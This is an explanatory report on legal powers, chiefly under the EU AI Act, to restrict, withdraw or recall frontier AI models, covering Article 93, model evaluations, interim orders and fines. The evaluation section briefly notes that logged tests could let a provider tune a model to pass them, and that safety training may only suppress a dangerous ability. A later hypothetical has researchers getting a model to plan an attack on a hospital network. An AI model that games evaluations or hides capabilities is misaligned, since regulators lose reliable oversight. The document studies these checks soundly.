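# Powers outside the United States to restrict, withdraw or recall frontier AI models

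## What it means to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model

A restriction power is any legal power to limit, suspend, withdraw or recall an AI model or service. Several governments outside the United States hold such powers. The most explicit is in the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. Enforcement of the rules that already applied began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the Act's timetable. China has regulated generative AI services since 2023. Italy and several other countries have used privacy law against individual chatbots, and India briefly told companies to seek permission before releasing untested models.

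These powers matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a handful of companies develop them in one country and supply them in many others. Much of the vocabulary of restriction, withdrawal and recall, especially in the EU, comes from the law on goods such as toys and power tools. It fits software on a remote server fairly well but is poorly suited to files that anyone can copy.

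### Model, system and service

The model is a set of weights, often many billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and they determine the model's output for a given input. Weights alone are of little use to a member of the public. *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that a model becomes an AI system only when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. The service is the continuing offer of that system to the public, with its accounts, servers and terms of use. OpenAI's GPT models, the ChatGPT application built on them and the offer of ChatGPT to people in Italy are therefore three different targets for a regulator.

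An order's effect depends on whether it targets a model or a service that uses the model. If a regulator takes a model off the market, every product that runs on it has to stop or switch to another model, including products from firms the regulator never investigated. The provider's own chatbot may keep running on an older model. An order against the chatbot service stops the chatbot whatever model it runs on, but other businesses can still buy access to the model.

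EU law places most duties on the provider. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether free or for a fee. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

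Placing a model or system on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models interprets this broadly to include downloads, cloud services, integration into an application, and access through an API, a connection over which other companies' software sends requests to the model. It also includes internal use if this is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for research and development before release falls outside the definition, so it cannot be withdrawn from the market.

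### Where the three words come from

Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, describes the AI Act as essentially product-safety legislation (Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*), and its vocabulary fits that description. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs how national authorities police goods, defines withdrawal as a measure to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as a measure aimed at getting back a product that an end user already has. If a child's car seat is defective, withdrawal removes it from warehouses and shops, and recall gets it back from parents. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) uses nearly the same definitions for consumer products in general.

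Neither regulation defines restriction. In practice it covers any limit short of a complete halt, such as allowing sale only on certain conditions or to certain buyers. Under the 2019 regulation, when a product endangers users or breaks the rules, the authority first requires the company to correct the problem. The correction may be a repair, a warning label, conditions to be met before sale, a halt to supply, a withdrawal or a recall. The company may also have to destroy the product or make it inoperable, which is the closest that older product law comes to switching something off. If the company does not act, or the danger persists, the authority must itself ensure that the product is restricted, prohibited, withdrawn or recalled.

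If a product poses a serious risk, meaning one that calls for rapid intervention, authorities must either ensure that it is withdrawn or recalled, where nothing else would remove the risk, or prohibit its supply. As a last resort, they can have content about the product removed from a website and, if that fails, have access to the site restricted.

The law firm Soulier Avocats' *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* explains that EU general product-safety law covers apps and other software but excludes services, although it does cover products that consumers receive as part of a service. A chatbot that people use through a website is hard to classify under this rule because it resembles both software and a service.

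### What the AI Act leaves undefined

The AI Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product law, keeping the meaning of withdrawal but adapting that of recall. Under Article 3, the recall of an AI system aims at its "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use". Including the last two options makes sense because users cannot physically return a chatbot to its provider.

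Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for an AI *system*, but not for a *model*. The 2026 amendments did not add a definition for models. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which marks the changes, has a revised definition of "safety component" and two new entries on smaller companies, but the same wording on withdrawal and recall. Yet the Commission's main power over general-purpose models, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, is to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

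Drafting history probably explains the mismatch. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI uses by risk, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The final definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" mention models as well as systems, but the definitions of withdrawal and recall do not mention models. This looks more like an oversight than a decision to leave two of Article 93's three remedies undefined for models.

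Restriction is the clearest of the three terms, because "making available on the market" expressly covers models. Recall is the least clear. A court could apply the definition for AI systems, under which disabling a model's use would count, or the one in product law, under which recall means the return of the product. The systems definition seems more sensible, but it refers to systems "made available to deployers", and the companies that receive a model are often downstream providers, which build it into their own products, rather than deployers. It is therefore unclear whether a recall must extend to those products. Recital 97 suggests that it must, since it envisages that the rules on models continue to apply after a model is integrated into a system. However, the recital concerns providers' duties and does not mention recall orders.

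It is also uncertain when a revised model counts as a new one. Providers revise hosted models often, and an order against "the model" would need to specify whether it covers a lightly retrained successor. The Commission can publish its own interpretation, but it accepts in its FAQ that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one.

### Hosted and open-weight models

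A hosted model runs on servers under its provider's control, and customers reach it over the internet. The provider can switch it off for everyone, refuse requests from one region, or remove a single feature such as image generation. None of these steps requires the customer's cooperation. Users can get around a regional block by routing traffic through another country, but the block still stops most ordinary use.

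Hosting also blurs the distinction between withdrawal and recall. When shops withdraw a kettle, the ones already sold keep working. But a provider supplies a hosted model again with every answer, so when it stops supplying the model, nobody can use it. A regulator could keep the two apart by treating withdrawal as a ban on new customers and recall as cutting off existing ones, though nothing in the Act requires that reading.

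An open-weight model is one whose provider has published the weights for others to download and run. The provider can withdraw it by taking the files off its own page and asking online model libraries to do the same. This stops people who do not yet have a copy from getting one, as long as nobody has reposted the files. Copies on other people's machines run without any contact with the provider. To recall them, every holder would have to delete their copy, and the provider often does not know who the holders are. Recalls of physical goods also miss some units, but a missed set of weights can be copied any number of times.

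| Order | Hosted model | Open-weight model already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider blocks a region, a class of customer or a feature | The provider can limit later downloads; existing copies keep all their functions |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops supply, which in practice ends current use as well | The provider removes the files; existing and reposted copies keep working |
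| Recall | The provider disables access for existing customers | Each holder would have to delete its copy; the provider cannot enforce or check this |

There is a legal difficulty as well as the technical one, because Article 93 is a power over providers, and most people who download a model do not become providers of it. The European Commission interprets the law to mean that someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for it only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. An order to the original provider would therefore not bind the many firms and hobbyists who run the model unchanged or with small changes. Authorities would have to pursue the larger firms separately, for instance as providers of the systems they have built on the model.

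### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act regulates systems by the risk of their use and models by their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into various other products. As a rough guide, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A model can meet these criteria without qualifying as general-purpose, or qualify without meeting them.

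Systemic risk is narrower and covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the models.

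Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure used as a guide for identifying general-purpose models. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take just under twelve days to reach that threshold.

A provider can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider; otherwise they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific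 panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All of these rules apply even if the provider publishes the model's weights.

The 10^25 threshold was still in the text of *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu in September 2026, after that year's amendments, despite a long argument over whether to change it. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. The MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for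 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had still not committed to an update, and tens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The critics have a point about the design, because the "high-impact" standard moves with the best models of the day while 10^25 is a fixed number. As the frontier advances, the presumption covers more models that are well behind it, and their providers have to argue that it should not apply to them. The threshold determines which providers carry the heavier duties, and so which ones the Commission watches most closely, but crossing it does not itself trigger a restriction.

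### Four kinds of power

Restriction powers outside the United States fall into four groups, which differ in what they target and in how much legal force they have.

- Laws aimed at models. The EU's AI Act is the leading case. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information and evaluate a model before the Commission turns to Article 93. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme step in that sequence.
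- Laws aimed at public services. China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as lead regulator.
- Older privacy or content laws put to new use. Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023 on the ground of how OpenAI handled personal data, before the AI Act existed. Such an order can take a chatbot offline without any finding about what the model is capable of.
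- Advice without legal force. India's IT ministry issued an advisory in March 2024 that told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested models to the public, and dropped that demand within weeks.

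## How the European Commission can order a model off the market

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A national regulator that wants such a model off the market has to ask the Commission to act. The AI Office does the daily work, and the Act defines references to it as references to the Commission. Articles 88 to 93 give the Commission powers that range from requesting documents to requesting a recall, and Article 101 adds fines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, explains in its overview of the Act's enforcement that the powers apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

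The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice. In them, the office checks how a provider assesses and reduces risks, and answers the provider's questions. It began holding them in 2025, a year before it could compel providers to act, and it keeps the formal powers for cases that the talks do not settle. The Commission could change this policy, because nothing in Articles 90 to 93 obliges it to talk first.

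### How a case begins

The Commission can open a case on its own initiative, and the Act lets some outsiders prompt one. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products in a member state, may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority's work requires it. A downstream provider may complain that the provider of the model it builds on has broken the rules. Members of the public have no direct way to prompt a case. The Future of Life Institute suggests that they could complain to a national authority, which could then turn to the Commission, but nobody has tested this reading.

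These outside routes matter more because the Commission has promised more trust to companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the Act's duties, and plans to concentrate on whether they follow it. Christoph reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed and that Meta has not. If a signatory has a problem that the code does not cover, it may be most likely to surface through a complaint from a downstream provider, since these companies receive technical documentation on the model and see how it behaves in their own products.

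According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can send the office a formal "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider, the Commission's rules for the panel require at least a simple majority of members to back it.

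The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter, according to SpringLex's copy of the same rules, *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It may ask the panel for more information in the meantime. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its powers. Articles 90 to 93 set the Commission no other deadline, and the Office can meet this one by deciding only to send a letter asking for documents.

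### Documents first, then access to the model

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can also make a request on behalf of the scientific panel, if the panel shows why it needs the information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

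An evaluation goes further than a request for information, because the AI Office or its experts examine the model themselves. The office must consult the AI Board first. The other conditions depend on the purpose of the evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding that the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. If it is investigating systemic risk, it can start without having requested any documents. An alert from the panel is the most obvious reason to start such an investigation, but there can be others.

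The Act mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, spells out how much this can include. The Commission may demand:

- access through an API, with minimum standards for speed and capacity so that a slow connection does not hold up the tests;
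- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure on which the provider hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The list is open-ended, so the Commission can require more access than the provider's own staff have. The provider must meet the deadline in the Commission's decision and may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity.

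An evaluator who uses only an API sees the model's output after the provider's filters have acted on it. An evaluator who has the weights can test the model without those filters, or retrain it to find out whether safety training has merely suppressed a dangerous ability. If the provider logs the tests, it could read the questions and adjust its model to pass them. An earlier draft would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" logging, according to Digital Watch's news report *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text requires them only to disable it.

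The regulation also limits these demands by requiring that access suit the purpose of the evaluation and that logging stay off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the tests require. A provider might object that the Act names source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act. This argument looks weak, since weights fit easily within the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means".

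Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. The Commission can choose them from applicants to an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may argue that an expert is unsuitable but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may struggle to find enough qualified people. Christoph describes the AI Office's own unit for systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them, which counts against some of them under the 12-month check.

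### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Under the Act, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access to the model or measures. Before an evaluation, the office can use the dialogue to ask about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. Before a measure, the dialogue also gives the provider a chance to settle.

A provider of a systemic-risk model may offer commitments to reduce the risk, such as keeping the model's autonomous coding tools switched off until it has added a particular safeguard. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by offering to change its behaviour, without any finding that it broke the law. Settling this way gives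 the Commission a result without litigation and lets the provider keep its model on the market.

Article 93 limits these settlements to commitments that address a systemic risk. If a provider in a dispute about its copyright policy promises to improve that policy, Article 93 does not let the Commission make the promise binding.

The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments. Under its implementing regulation, it can also reopen them if the measures turn out not to work, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine the provider for the breach alone, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested", whereas the provider itself offers a commitment. The Commission could argue that the breach infringes the Act in some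 other way, or it could request the same safeguard as a measure and fine the provider if it refuses. When legislators gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems in 2026, they made the breach of a binding commitment punishable in itself.

### The three measures in Article 93

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's copy of the text in force lists three, with different conditions.

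| Point in Article 93(1) | What the Commission may request | Condition beyond "necessary and appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | The provider must have a duty under those articles |
| (b) Mitigation | Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
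| (c) Market removal | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None stated |

Articles 53 and 54 set out the basic duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

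The compliance power in point (a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the heavier duties for systemic-risk models. If a provider did too little to protect a frontier model's weights from theft, the Commission could fine the provider for breaking Article 55. But to request better security, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk. Point (c) requires no evaluation, so Article 93, read literally, makes it easier to request the model's withdrawal than to request better security.

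### Last resort or free-standing power

Point (c) can be read in two ways. On the ladder reading, market removal is the last step in a sequence. The Commission must first establish a breach or a systemic risk, and must have tried milder measures or have good reason to think they would fail. On the free-standing reading, the Commission can request removal whenever this is necessary and appropriate, even if there has been no breach or evaluation.

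Commentators, including Christoph, tend to favour the ladder reading. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall as requests for "serious cases". Neither Christoph nor the note bases this reading on the wording of point (c), but another part of the Act supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 164*, which reproduces the relevant part of the preamble, presents removal from the market as one way to enforce "compliance with the obligations". On that view, the Commission can remove a model only if its provider has broken an obligation.

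The rules on AI systems support the same reading. Article 82 expressly lets a national authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The chapter's provisions on models contain no equivalent. If the legislators had wanted the Commission to be able to remove a model whose provider had done nothing wrong, they could have used the same language. A court might also want to avoid the odd result described above, in which a drastic remedy has fewer conditions than a mild one.

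The free-standing reading relies on the text of Article 93, which lists three powers separately and requires an evaluation only for the mitigation power. If the legislators had wanted an evaluation before a withdrawal, they could have repeated the condition in the next point. Recital 164 can help a court interpret the article, but under EU case law it cannot override it. The recital also lists mitigation of "identified systemic risks" alongside removal, so it does not clearly limit removal to cases of breach.

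The choice between the readings would matter in at least two situations. First, a provider may have complied with every duty, but its model turns out after release to have an unforeseen dangerous ability. The Commission could ask for withdrawal at once on the free-standing reading, but on the ladder reading it would first have to evaluate the model and consider mitigation. Second, providers of models released before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027. Until then there may be no breach for the Commission to enforce against, so on the ladder reading it would need an evaluation showing systemic risk to ask for withdrawal.

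The wording does not support a fixed sequence of steps, but it still limits the Commission's discretion. A withdrawal is hardly "necessary" if a software update would remove the danger, and EU law in any case requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works. The Commission would need evidence that no milder measure was enough, and an evaluation is its best source. A court would probably not insist on every earlier step, but the Commission would find its request hard to defend if it had skipped the evaluation. If the provider had refused to give the evaluators access, the refusal would itself be a breach and would strengthen the case for removal on either reading.

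Article 93 also sets no time limit on a restriction and does not specify what a provider must show to get its model back on the market. Such gaps are common. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven. None gave a complete account of when a stopped system may resume.

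### How much force a request has

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures but does not state that providers must comply. The Commission can enforce a request mainly through Article 101, which lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out the measure. The Future of Life Institute also points to Article 53, which obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission, so ignoring a request may breach that duty as well.

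The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

The same maximum applies to all four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure. A company that refuses to hand over its model's weights therefore risks as large a fine as one that refuses a recall. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The lower figures may come from the Act's rules on AI systems, which have a separate tier for misleading information.

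The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, when it sets the amount of the fine. Before imposing the fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose it. If the infringement is a continuing refusal, the five years start on the day the refusal ends. Each step in the investigation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years.

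The European Commission can request a model's withdrawal before it opens proceedings for a fine, as its implementing regulation confirms. But it can fine a provider for ignoring the request only at the end of those proceedings, and the provider can keep supplying the model in the meantime. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before then with an interim measure, which is an order rather than a request.

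Apart from fines, the Commission has few ways to compel a provider to comply. It has no clear power to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day a company disobeys. Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to calculate a penalty, and the implementing regulation sets time limits for them, but Article 101 authorises only fines. An implementing regulation cannot create a penalty that the Act lacks, so these mentions appear to be left over from drafting. Articles 91 to 93 also do not let the Commission enter a provider's offices, block its website or instruct a cloud company to shut the model down. Older product law requires the authority to act itself if the company does not, but Article 93 has no such requirement.

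A provider could therefore find it cheaper to be fined than to withdraw its model. If the model's EU customers brought in a fifth of the provider's worldwide revenue, a year off the EU market would cost far more than a fine of 3% of that revenue. The Commission could presumably fine the provider again if it kept refusing, but each fine would need new findings and another hearing. Open defiance still seems unlikely, because most large companies would also weigh the damage to their reputation and to their other dealings with the Commission. A provider would more plausibly dispute whether the measure was necessary and keep the model available during the dispute.

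### The route against AI systems

National market surveillance authorities in the EU can also act against most AI systems, meaning the products that people use. Under Article 79 of the Act, an authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority follows the same steps as under product law. The company normally has at most 15 working days to act, and if it does not, the authority must step in on its national market. Article 83 gives authorities a similar power over formal faults, such as missing paperwork, that a company fails to correct.

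However, the AI Office has replaced national authorities as the supervisor of the best-known chatbots. The EU made this change in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on 24 July 2026 that took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 75* now makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT falls into the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. National authorities still supervise a shop's customer-service bot that runs on an OpenAI model. As an exception, they also supervise some systems whose provider developed the model, including those used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement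 and the courts.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's supervision can still ask the office to investigate, and the office must reply within four months. Before the AI Office restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the authority in each country affected. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model inside, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

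The final text of the amendments, published by the Council of the EU (2026), gives the AI Office stronger powers against systems than Article 93 gives the Commission against models. The office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a court's permission where national law requires it. If the office finds a company is breaking the Act, Article 75c requires it to adopt a decision and, where relevant, to order the company to remedy the breach within a reasonable period. The office must publish the decision.

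| | General-purpose model | AI system supervised by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Articles 75 to 75d |
| Form of the final step | A request | An order |
| Need to show a breach | Disputed for market removal | Yes, for a decision under Article 75c |
| Inspection of premises | No | Yes |
| Commitments | Only to reduce systemic risk | To comply with any relevant rule |
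| Daily penalties | No clear power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The daily penalties could make refusal expensive. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day on average, the limit would be €5 million for each day it disobeyed. Article 75c refers clumsily to "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", but the legislators almost certainly meant the daily average, because a penalty of 5% of a year's turnover every day would be absurd. The office can also impose an ordinary fine and recover the cost of its investigation from the company.

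The detailed procedure was still unfinished in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, broadly supported the draft rules on access to the case file and on time limits, but asked for more protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The AI Office's powers come from the Act itself, so it can probably use those powers before the rules are finished.

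The greater weakness of this route is that it can enforce few duties so far. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 for some uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the AI Office can act against a general chatbot mainly for a prohibited practice, such as harmful manipulation, or for breaking transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content. Neither covers a model that can plan a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The Act treats those dangers as systemic risks of the model, so the Commission has to make a request under Article 93 to deal with them, even if almost everyone uses the model through its provider's own chatbot.

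## Urgent EU orders and the provider's right to be heard

A provider that disputes an Article 93 request can keep its model on the market during the dispute. In an emergency, however, the Commission can order interim measures against the provider of any general-purpose model, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission gave itself this power in Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), an online copy of the text. On paper, this is the quickest way to stop a frontier model in the EU, but it is open to challenge because the AI Act itself does not provide for interim measures against models.

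### The conditions for an interim order

The Commission can issue an interim order only before it opens proceedings. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows interim measures in the context of proceedings. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the limit was arbitrary, because investigations of complex models take time and the Commission may find a serious risk partway through. The Commission kept the limit despite this objection.

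The limit gives the Commission a reason to delay opening proceedings. The Commission loses little by waiting, because it can demand information, evaluate the model and request measures before proceedings open. The delay may disadvantage the provider, because the regulation gives it access to the Commission's file only later, with the preliminary findings. Article 5(3) also leaves unclear whether an order lapses once proceedings open. It probably does not, because otherwise the Commission would end the order's protection by taking the next step in the case.

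The Commission must also show urgency. The English text refers to a risk of "serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds", which is hard to parse because grounds cannot be damaged. In the German version, the serious damage relates only to health, and safety requirements and other public interests are separate grounds. All official language versions of EU law have equal authority, and where they differ the Court of Justice looks at the purpose of the rule. A court would probably require a risk of serious damage in every case, because the Commission would be interrupting a company's business before establishing a breach. The damage need not be physical, since the public interests that the AI Act protects include fundamental rights and democracy.

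The awkward phrase probably comes from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the product-safety regulation, where similar words describe when an authority may act without hearing a company first. Article 5(3) uses them as a ground for the order itself. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computing and internet companies, asked the Commission to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk if it kept the power at all, but the final text does not include that test.

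Finally, the Commission needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears, on the evidence so far, to have broken the AI Act. Competition law uses the same test, and the EU courts have not made it very hard to meet in that field. In *La Cinq* (1992), the Court of First Instance held that the Commission had been wrong to require a "clear and flagrant" infringement.

Danger alone therefore does not justify an urgent order, because the Commission also needs a prima facie case that the provider broke a rule. Suppose that, a week after a model's release, outside researchers get it to plan a working attack on a hospital's network. If the provider never tested for such abilities, it has probably broken its duty to assess systemic risks, which would give the Commission its case. If the provider tested thoroughly and missed the problem, the Commission would struggle to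 identify a rule it broke. But once the provider knew about the attack, leaving the model unchanged would probably breach its duty to mitigate the risk, so this gap in the Commission's power might last only days. For models released before August 2025, the gap lasts until August 2027.

If these conditions are met, the Commission can choose the measure. The regulation's only example is "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", but the Commission could also choose something milder, such as an order to switch off one feature. Uuk wanted the regulation to state that interim measures also apply to models already in use. The Commission did not add this, but the existing wording probably suffices, because "making available" in the AI Act covers any commercial supply, not only the first. CCIA Europe warned that an order against a model could disrupt many products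 built on it and could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

### What Article 5(3) leaves out

Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for a provisional order and does not require the Commission to specify one. Under both the Digital Services Act and Regulation 1/2003, the main regulation on enforcing EU competition law, an interim decision applies for a specified period, which the Commission may renew if necessary. Article 5(3) also does not oblige the Commission to open proceedings afterwards, so in theory a provisional order could stay in place for years without any decision on whether the provider broke the law. The general principle of proportionality should prevent this, since the Commission could not justify an urgent measure once the urgency had passed, but the provider might have to go to court to make that argument.

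The article also does not require evaluating the model, consulting the AI Board or hearing the provider before making the order. The Board's omission is odd, because the AI Office must consult it even before evaluating a model.

The most practical gap is that the four grounds for a fine in Article 101, as the European Commission reproduces them, do not include disobeying an interim measure. The Digital Services Act and Regulation 1/2003 both make this punishable. The Commission could still fine the provider for the infringement that prompted the order, and treat the disobedience as a sign of the infringement's gravity. Or it could repeat the order as a request under Article 93, since Article 101 allows a fine for refusing one. Either way, the penalties for disobeying the formal order would be weaker than those for refusing the request, although the order would be legally binding.

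### The disputed legal basis

The regulation is an implementing act, so it cannot add to the AI Act. In a 2014 judgment on an EU job-search network, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use an implementing act to amend or supplement the parent law, even on non-essential points. Article 5(3) is therefore valid only if it spells out a power that the AI Act already contains.

The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its basis. Article 92(6), in the European Commission's copy, calls for rules on "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations". Article 101(6) calls for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" in proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions orders to take a model off the market. The regulation's opening article, which lists what the regulation covers, does not mention interim measures, and no recital explains them.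 One recital refers to steps the Commission can take before opening proceedings, but the only steps it names are to investigate and to "request measures".

CCIA Europe argued in April 2026 that the AI Act and the product-safety regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that the Commission should delete Article 5(3) from the draft. The Act's wording supports this reading. Article 79 expressly provides for provisional measures against systems, but the chapter on enforcement against models has no equivalent. For online platforms and competition, the main law contains both the power to order interim measures and its limits. In objecting to another part of the draft, BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, pointed out that Article 92 is a power to evaluate models, not to intervene in them. BSA did not discuss Article 5(3), but the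 same objection applies to it.

The legislators also had a recent chance to add the power. The Commission published its draft, including Article 5(3), on 12 March 2026, and Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act less than four months later through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments expanded the AI Office's powers over AI systems, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, but Article 93 is unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text. Courts rarely infer much from what legislators leave unchanged, but the omission makes it harder to argue that the legislators overlooked the point.

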